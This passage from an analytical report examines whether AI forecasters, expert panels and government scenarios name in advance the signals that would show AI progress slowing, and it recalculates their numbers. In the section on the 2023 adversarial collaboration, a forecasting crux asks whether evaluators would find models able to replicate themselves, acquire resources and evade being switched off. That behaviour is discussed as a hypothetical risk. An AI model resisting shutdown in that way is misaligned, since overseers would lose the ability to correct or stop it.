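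Refusals like these could make AI progress look slower than it is. As AI becomes more useful, more people decline to work without it, and the trial loses the developers and tasks that AI helps most. A forecaster who had registered "no speedup in METR's next trial" as a sign of a slowdown could therefore have mistaken improvement for a slowdown. Such a forecast would need a rule for handling dropouts, or one of the designs that METR is now considering, such as giving every developer the same fixed tasks.

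### Milestones for Anthropic's date

In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The advice itself said only that such systems could emerge that soon. Anthropic defines powerful AI as systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work independently for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

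In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt turned this into something people could test. He would consider the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the following:

- run AI research with almost no human help
- do nearly all the remote work of research and development at most companies and laboratories
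- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Because Anthropic had not stated a probability, he assumed it meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

The only intermediate predictions Greenblatt could find came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, so even Anthropic was probably short of 90% eight months after the six-month deadline. Greenblatt thinks the share of code is a poor measure because Anthropic's staff reported speedups of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of their committed code.

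To supply better milestones, he compressed the schedule in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. The schedule starts in October 2025, with research engineers working about 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | Roughly met in spring 2026 |
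| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | Task length not met; speedup uncertain |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months | Apparently not met |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | | No public sign of it |
| February 2027 | AI research fully automated | | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | | Not yet due |

The task lengths refer to ordinary engineering work inside an AI company. Greenblatt suggested estimating them by halving METR's 50% horizon. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, which would halve to at least one working day. If the newest models can do a week's work on tests like METR's, as Faisal reported in November, halving gives about two and a half days. Reaching two weeks would take two more doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. By that measure, AI is about a year behind the June milestone.

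The speedups are harder to establish. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring came from a poll of 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, and the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 times for technical staff as a whole and 1.75 times for research engineering. He also proposed a rough formula for how a staff speedup *s* affects the pace of AI progress:

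overall pace = 1/3 + 2/3 × *s*^0.55

The first term is the one-third of progress that he attributes to larger training runs, which faster staff would not speed up. From METR's later assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project derived an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, which under this formula corresponds to staff working about 3.7 times as fast. Including other companies' models lowers the acceleration to 1.3, which corresponds to staff working about twice as fast. Progress in October was therefore somewhere between the March and September milestones, which is too wide a range to tell whether Anthropic had met the June milestone.

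One milestone in Greenblatt's schedule was that AI would usually complete large, easily checked software projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language, by October or November 2026. But by March he had already seen AI systems finish projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. These projects alone would have suggested that Anthropic's date was on track, but the length of ordinary engineering tasks suggested that it was not.

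Greenblatt himself had expected progress to be three or four times slower than the schedule, so that by December 2026 it would only match the schedule's entry for March. It reached that stage around April. In the discussion of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a reader had objected that he was relying on a doubling time of about seven months when recent results suggested about three and a half, and the reader's figure turned out to be closer.

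Greenblatt's post also set out how people should respond to different outcomes in 2026. If progress fell between his forecast and the schedule, he would expect AI sooner and Anthropic should probably expect it later. Something like that happened, and in the spring he moved his forecast earlier. *When AI builds itself* gives no new date for AI that can build its successor, and a timeline in it marks that stage "20XX?".

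He was more precise about encouraging results than disappointing ones. If the June milestones had arrived on time, he would have given full automation of AI research a 20% chance by early 2027 and moved his median to around mid-2029. If progress was "substantially slower" than he expected, or AI was still not seriously speeding up engineers near the end of 2026, he would move his forecast later, but he didn't say by how much. He also gave no figure for a confirmed low result in his response to the Mythos survey, though a confirmed fourfold speedup would have brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from four years away to about 1.3.

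He did consider movement in both directions. He expected the most likely outcome for 2026 to make his dates slightly later, and noted that a smaller chance of a large move earlier balanced this. But readers could have checked his response to the unlikely good news much more easily than his response to the likely disappointment.

Anthropic says progress could stall if larger models bring diminishing returns, if research judgment doesn't improve with more computing power and data, or if chips and electricity run short. The company considers a stall unlikely and says it has "not yet seen that curve bend". A bend could signal a slowdown, but Anthropic doesn't say which measure would have to bend, by how much or by when.

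### Scoring the forecasts afterwards

Cotra is unusual in having published confident short-term predictions that could fail. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Several failures on the easier tasks would have been surprising, so those tasks could have served as signs of a slowdown.

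Cotra scored them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a *Pokémon* game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel and seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film, but she could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, it had found mathematical results good enough for a leading journal, though it had perhaps not written them up well enough, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding.

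Overall, Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not think this should automatically raise her probabilities for much larger developments, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. This caution is reasonable, but without a fixed rule for how early successes change the larger forecast, readers can't tell how failures would have changed it.

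Todd's review in October 2026 covered many more people. He compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with the results so far. The forecasts came from his own March 2025 essay, his and other groups' answers on a forecasting panel called LEAP, a survey of AI researchers, and statements by company leaders. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected too little, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had assumed that what these leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

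| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

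The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Some of the slower forecasts were more accurate about the economy, since most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

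Because the review scored the forecasts in October, it reveals more underestimates than overestimates. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026, a higher score at any point in the year shows that the prediction was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Cotra's August scoring has the same bias. Todd acknowledges that his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

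Todd also chose which forecasts to include and was one of the people being scored, though he was open about his mistakes. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and both misses were on tests of mathematics or programming, where AI has improved fastest. A different selection, with more questions about running a business or doing other messy work, might have favored forecasters who expected slower progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* takes a safer approach by scoring a survey in which every participant got the same questions.

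## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

People who write essays about AI choose which future events to discuss, whereas everyone on a panel or in a tournament answers the same questions, chosen by the organisers. Organisers can therefore learn what forecasters would see as signs of a slowdown, even if those forecasters would never have mentioned any themselves, but only by asking. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get useful forecasts from groups, has asked a few questions about such signs and many more about what would follow if AI advanced quickly.

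### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and agree in advance what evidence should bring their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were specialists who worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

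Their main task was to find cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. The researchers chose 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour, from about 250 ideas. All but one had a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

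The two groups' strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A no would make the worried group less worried, because AI would have improved for several more years without these abilities becoming apparent. But their median estimate would fall only to 22.8%, from 25% at the start of the project, because they already thought a no was three times as likely as a yes.

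In a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to this crux would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5%.

The table compares it with three other questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not balance exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
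|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

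Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including one on economic growth and one on whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps by itself. Many other questions about AI's abilities were also weak cruxes.

The distant target date explains some of this. If someone moves the arrival of powerful AI from 2035 to 2045, that still leaves 55 years for a catastrophe to happen before 2100. The two groups also gave powerful AI similar chances of arriving by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A ten-year delay would be a major change for a forecaster who expects the Automated Coder in 2028, so a weak crux in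 this study could still be a strong sign of a slowdown for a timeline forecast.

The study's questions about investment and a pause came closest to naming slowdown signals in advance. The investment question has a measure, a threshold, a date and a stated effect, and among the worried group it ranked eighth of the 37 questions by value of information. Few individual forecasters who publish their own timelines have been as precise. But the threshold is a collapse in investment to a quarter of the 2021 level, so a year or two of flat spending would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested looking for more "red and green flags", events that would greatly raise or lower one side's estimate even if they are unlikely.

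The crux about dangerous abilities is harder to interpret as a sign of a slowdown. A "no" answer could mean that AI had progressed slowly, but also that companies had trained their models well or that evaluators had missed something.

The participants also never stated what they would believe if the answer turned out to be no. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it from their other answers, a method that always produces a figure but does not show that any participant would accept it. In a ten-minute version of almost the same question, the worried group's median after a no was 12%, so the study does not establish how far they would really move. Participants appear under aliases, so outsiders will not be able to check in 2030 whether any particular person kept to their numbers.

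Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would watch the median superforecaster, and the worried group would watch five well-known alignment researchers. It's sensible to learn from people you trust, but these questions don't specify what would change those people's minds.

### Conditional trees

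*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another way the institute tried to find good questions. A conditional tree starts with an ultimate question, here whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adds earlier events that would make that outcome more or less likely. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

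Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each of the 75 questions would change their minds, spending about a minute on each question and longer on a shortlist. The researchers compared the shortlisted questions with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

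That result is promising, but the sample is very small. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Most of its score came from one superforecaster, whose answer made up roughly a third of the combined score of all seven interview questions for that year.

By default, interviewers asked for a series of increasingly strong signs that risk was rising. They occasionally asked about falling risk, for instance when someone already thought extinction very likely. A higher score for these questions therefore does not mean that the method is good at finding signs of a slowdown.

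Some of the questions imply slowdown signals anyway. One asked whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years until 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 33% chance on average, and a yes would multiply their estimates of the risk of extinction by an average of 2.5. If one person held both of those averages, a no, meaning slower revenue growth, would have to cut their estimate by about three quarters, since 0.33 × 2.5 + 0.67 × 0.26 = 1. The experts' averages were 17% and 1.2, which imply a cut of only about 4% by the same calculation.

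Another question shows why forecasters need to explain what they would infer from a disappointing outcome. The question was whether, by 2070, the world would still have no AGI that was both very capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably acted as people intended. A yes would lower the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk to 0.8 times their previous level on average, but raise the experts' to 1.5 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that there was probably no AGI at all. The experts may have been thinking of AGI that existed but was not aligned.

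McCaslin and colleagues say future work could check, starting in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as they said they would in their conditional forecasts.

### Questions on Metaculus and Manifold

For their comparison, McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms, about 95% of them from Metaculus and Manifold. They put 191, or 72%, in an "Acceleration" category, which covers AI's abilities and investment in AI. The name is a little misleading, because a question such as "Will AI do this by 2030?" can also resolve no. The other three categories were alignment, harms from AI, and social, political or economic questions. The four categories don't separate questions about a plateau or an AI winter from questions about when a capability will arrive.

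None of the ten popular questions that they tested is about whether progress will stall. The subjects include the Turing test, brain emulation, AI-made films, chess and robot football. The closest question is about restrictions on computing power, which would be a deliberate slowdown. The question about films had 1,023 traders on Manifold, and the one about brain emulation had 424 forecasters on Metaculus. The ten were chosen for their popularity, so there may be questions about an AI winter that this sample missed.

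Far more people answer questions about when AGI will arrive. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal publication, reports about 1,800 participants for the Metaculus forecasts. It gives February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for the more demanding "general AI", so the choice of definition alone moves the forecast by more than five years.

A question about when AGI will arrive does record a slowdown in one sense, because the community's date moves later when forecasters lose confidence. But the date alone doesn't show which observation changed their minds, or whether they had expected it to do so. A separate question about whether the doubling time will lengthen, along with a forecast of AGI's arrival conditional on the answer, would show in advance how forecasters expect that observation to change their date.

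A question about whether AI will reach a certain level by a given date can also provide a strong signal of a slowdown, depending on the forecaster's estimates. One of the popular questions was whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. On average, the experts who answered gave this a 60% chance and would multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by 1.4 if it happened. Someone with those averages would cut the estimate by 60% if it didn't. Only four experts answered, though, and few people making plans today can wait until 2040 for the result.

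### A pilot survey on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines training compute with the quality of algorithms. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

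The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones by 2027. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that learning whether AI reaches this milestone would resolve most of the disagreement.

This is true if AI reaches the milestone, but probably not if it fails to. Suppose both groups gave AI a 20% chance of reaching it. By conservation of expected evidence, failure should lower the superforecasters' estimate from 8% to 5.5%, but the specialists' only from 20% to 19.9%. The gap would grow from 12 points to more than 14. Group medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, and the 20% chance of reaching the milestone is invented, but the example shows why METR would also need to ask what forecasters would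 think if AI missed the milestone. All the conditions in METR's published results involve AI reaching a milestone or progress accelerating.

The same omission matters even more for RE-Bench, the set of day-long research-engineering tasks that *AI 2027* had used. Both groups said they would learn little from AI outperforming people on it, since many already expected this by 2027. Failure to do so by then could therefore be strong evidence of a slowdown. For a specialist who was 90% sure that AI would succeed, failure should change the forecast nine times as much as success.

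### The slow scenario in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's largest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Its questions usually specify a measure and a date. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of American work hours, about four times the level at the time, and use 7% of the country's electricity. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI seems to have done this already.

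One question in the first survey, in the summer of 2025, offered three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. They represented slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could:

- handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours
- make a three-minute song that listeners would judge as good as a major label's
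- plan and book a week's family holiday
- control household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes

A critic objected that even this slow scenario assumed large gains, which left no suitable option for respondents who expected a stall. The critic also noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. Presenting so much progress as the minimum might also have influenced what respondents considered normal.

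One of the report's writers, replying in a personal capacity, said the question had asked for the "best matching" scenario, so someone who expected a stall could choose the slow scenario and someone who expected even faster progress could choose the rapid one. The writer added that the question was not meant to capture extreme outcomes, that other questions covered a wider range, and that extra scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some respondents had complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

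The reply explains how someone who expects a stall should answer, but the results still cannot distinguish a stall from several years of moderate improvement. Both count as "slow", although they would have very different implications for someone who expects AGI by 2030.

On software, though, the slow scenario did describe slow progress. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was just over two hours in August 2025, so reaching eight hours only at the end of 2030 would mean doubling about once every three years, compared with every few months on METR's trend. If METR's tasks are a fair guide to freelance work, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in early 2026. The critic's objection is stronger for robots and for AI's general competence than for programming.

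The critic also noticed that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The institute first reported the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But these were predicted shares of votes, and a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

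Panelists with very different beliefs about a slowdown can give the same answer. Suppose one is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will call progress slow. Another sees a 25% chance of an obvious slowdown, in which 90% of the panel would call progress slow, and a 75% chance of faster progress, in which only 10% would. The second panelist's average prediction is also 30%, since 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30.

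In December 2025 the institute corrected the white paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also reworded its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 28% for the slow scenario is likewise an expected share of votes, not the panel's probability of a slowdown.

### How the panel's forecasts have changed

In its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

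That was a large miss, but the test was very coarse. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous leading models had solved three between them. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. If GPT-5.2 had solved one fewer, its score would have been 27%, which a forecaster who had set a slowdown threshold at 30% would have counted as a slowdown.

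Critics have disputed how the institute summarises LEAP as well as how it words the questions. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post about the fifth survey made the answers sound more bullish than the full report did. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, so Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

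The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked panelists again, as the first had, to estimate how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that.

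These changes went in both directions within a single panel, after nine months in which most measures of AI progress rose quickly. They do not show whether anyone followed a plan. To find out, the institute would have had to ask panelists in 2025 what they would conclude from particular results in 2026.

Survey respondents also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The last two columns show how long each doubling would have to take for the median forecasts to be correct.

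| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time during 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 7 months | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 7 months | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 8 months | 85–93 months |

METR's estimate at the time was about four months. All three groups' forecasts therefore implied an immediate slowdown, then a much sharper one, though few panelists probably worked this out. They answered the two questions separately, and some may have expected METR's test to stop working well at longer horizons.

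On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came close to the other two medians. One result can't establish a trend, but after this one, the experts' forecast would be accurate only if there were almost no further progress in the more than seven months left in the year.

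Because the implied doubling times differ so much, the same observation can be evidence of a slowdown for one forecaster and of acceleration for another. If the horizon doubled every nine months in 2027, someone who expected it to double every four months should move their dates later, while an expert whose forecasts implied at least 29 months should move them earlier.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The definition required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, a forecaster with these numbers would give a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057.

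The same survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Asking about obstacles helps identify possible causes of a slowdown, but a signal also needs an observation that would show an obstacle was taking effect. Another LEAP question comes closer to providing one. It asks what share of the expert panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that each of several cognitive limitations is still serious in the best AI systems. If panelists also said how each result would change their date for AGI, this could become a registered signal, although the answer would be four years away.

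### Slow progress as a condition

In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, forecasters stated for the first time what they would expect if progress was slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress by 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

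These answers give the size of the change, which most forecasters leave out. They concern AI's effects and not when AGI will arrive, but they show that experts can answer such questions. Even in the slow scenario, AI becomes a capable assistant, so no expert had to say what they would expect if progress stalled. The median expert still expected cybercrime losses to more than double in that scenario.

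In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. Such an order also would not necessarily cause a slowdown, since restricting who can use a finished model need not delay the development of the next one.

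## Government scenarios and company safety frameworks

Governments have to prepare for slow AI progress as well as fast, and many write scenarios to do so, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures. AI companies have written safety frameworks, which tie precautions to what their models can do. Both governments and companies allow for slow progress in these documents, but they rarely name an observation that would show progress was slowing.

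### The OECD's four futures

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence from before November 2025 and interviewed nine technical experts. They considered all four scenarios plausible and gave none a probability.

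In the stall scenario, progress levels off soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have extensive knowledge and can do some university-level mathematics, but they still fabricate information. People have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results. The systems keep notes instead of forming lasting memories, and they lose coherence on long tasks. Companies still keep finding new uses for them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this future to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

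They list several possible causes of a stall. Larger models and more training in reasoning might bring smaller gains, developers might run short of computing power or data, or investment might fall sharply. In each case, no new idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, makes up for it. They also argue against this scenario, saying that researchers will probably find some useful new algorithms by 2030 and that even a disappointing larger model should be slightly better than the last one. Most of the experts they interviewed expected something between the slow and continuing scenarios, though some thought a stall plausible.

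Hobbs and colleagues list falling investment as a cause of slower progress, but they don't say how large the fall would have to be, so it could mean a drop of 5% or of 75%. They come closest to a threshold in their estimates of task length. For software, the stall scenario assumes that the 50% time horizon stops growing at twice its 2025 level. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in the accelerating scenario it takes 10% less time.

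The paper gives these estimates only for mid-2030, but its assumptions are simple enough to calculate earlier values from. The table starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, and the first doubling takes seven months.

| Scenario | November 2026 | December 2027 | Mid-2030 (OECD's figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4 hours (rounded down) |
| Slows | 8.5 hours | 18 hours | 48 hours |
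| Continues | 10 hours | 37 hours | 576 hours |
| Accelerates | 11 hours | 66 hours | More than 730 hours |

The last three scenarios are almost the same in November 2026. METR's measurements of single models are far too imprecise to distinguish 8.5 hours from 11, so a reader following the OECD's curves could not have told which of the three was happening.

Progress was faster than in all four scenarios. Faisal reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. METR's January revision of its test explains only part of the gap. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and starting the curves from that higher figure would lift the accelerating scenario only to about 17 hours. AI is already close to the level that the slow scenario reaches in mid-2030.

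Evidence against the stall scenario appeared even sooner. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the month the OECD published its paper, and even the low end of Cotra's interval for it, 5.3 hours, is above the scenario's ceiling. In mathematics, the paper records a top score of 20% on FrontierMath in 2025, and Todd's October review put the top score at 94%. The scenario's descriptions of robots and lasting memory have held up better.

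These results rule out a plateau at the 2025 level in software and mathematics, but not a later stall. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. If a stall can begin at any time, no result before 2030 can rule one out.

The OECD could make the scenarios easier to test by using its own capability indicators, which score AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas such as language, problem solving and vision. In the stall scenario no score changes by 2030, while in the slow scenario four rise by one point. But the scale is coarse, and in each of two variants of the stall scenario one score can rise. The OECD would have to say how many scores must be unchanged, and by what date, for progress to count as stalled.

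The paper's one warning with a date concerns the computing power that companies use to train models to reason, which had been growing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this growth might hit a limit in 2026, after which reasoning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. They don't say how much that would slow capability gains. The time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November, and nobody had made a prediction that this could contradict. Either the limit had not yet taken effect or it mattered less than one might have feared.

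The second *International AI Safety Report* covers much the same range, but this is weak confirmation because members of its writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues. The nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also included Yoshua Bengio, who led the report.

### Britain's Slow Burn

Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), without estimating their likelihood. Progress slows in two of them. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power is limited, current designs reach their limits and developers lack good data for many specialised jobs. A market correction in 2028 also puts many start-ups out of business.

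In this scenario, as in the survey panel's slow one, AI still improves a great deal. By 2030 it writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. It remains poor at open-ended tasks and at retaining skills it learns on the job. It speeds up AI research but doesn't fully automate it. Public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems hold back adoption, so the economy gains little.

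In Open Frontier, the other slow scenario, AI has much the same abilities, but cheap open models spread widely and displace many more workers. Job losses in that scenario would therefore be a misleading measure of whether capabilities had slowed.

GO-Science gives a late starting date for the slowdown. In its fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only from 2029. The scenarios could therefore look similar until 2028, and rapid progress in 2027 would be only weak evidence against Slow Burn. The Slow Burn narrative also gives no measured level of capability that would confirm the scenario.

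GO-Science wrote an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. In the slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", the leading systems of 2030 were only slightly better than those of 2023 and 2024. In the new set, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than that of 2026. GO-Science had good reason to raise the minimum, since it cites a rise in METR's time horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But the new set no longer includes a scenario in which progress stalls.

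It also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty from adoption and added a more optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, in which people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms.

### From a description to a signal

A slow-progress scenario describes what the world would look like if progress were slow, but an event in it is a sign of slow progress only if it would be less likely under fast progress. For example, AI writes nearly all code in the Slow Burn scenario, but it would in the faster scenarios too, so seeing this happen would hardly help tell which scenario was unfolding.

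The market correction might be a more useful signal. Suppose a reader gives slow progress a 30% chance, and puts the chance of a correction in 2028 at 50% if progress is slow and 25% if it isn't. A correction should then raise the reader's probability of slow progress to 46%, and its absence should lower it to 22%. These numbers are invented, but the scenario would need numbers like them to count as a registered signal. Scenario writers have a reason to leave them out, since GO-Science wants officials to test policies against every future, and officials might ignore a scenario labelled 10% likely. Leaving them out is sensible for planning, but it means that nobody can score the scenarios as forecasts.

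### RAND's ratings of the evidence

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate how robust the main signals about AI timelines are. One of these signals is scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the size of a training run and a model's performance.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Computing power alone does not produce capability |
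| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and participants are unrepresentative |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New designs or training methods might break the pattern |
| Predictions of particular years | Low | Forecasters have no track record on AGI |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

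The ratings cover consistency and independence, not how accurately a signal predicts a date. The high rating for shifting forecasts warrants some caution because many forecasters react to the same news.

Sarma and colleagues also list five areas for officials to monitor, including novel reasoning, the automation of AI research and spending on computing power. They explain what progress in each area would signal but include no matching column for a lack of progress, although some entries could be read either way.

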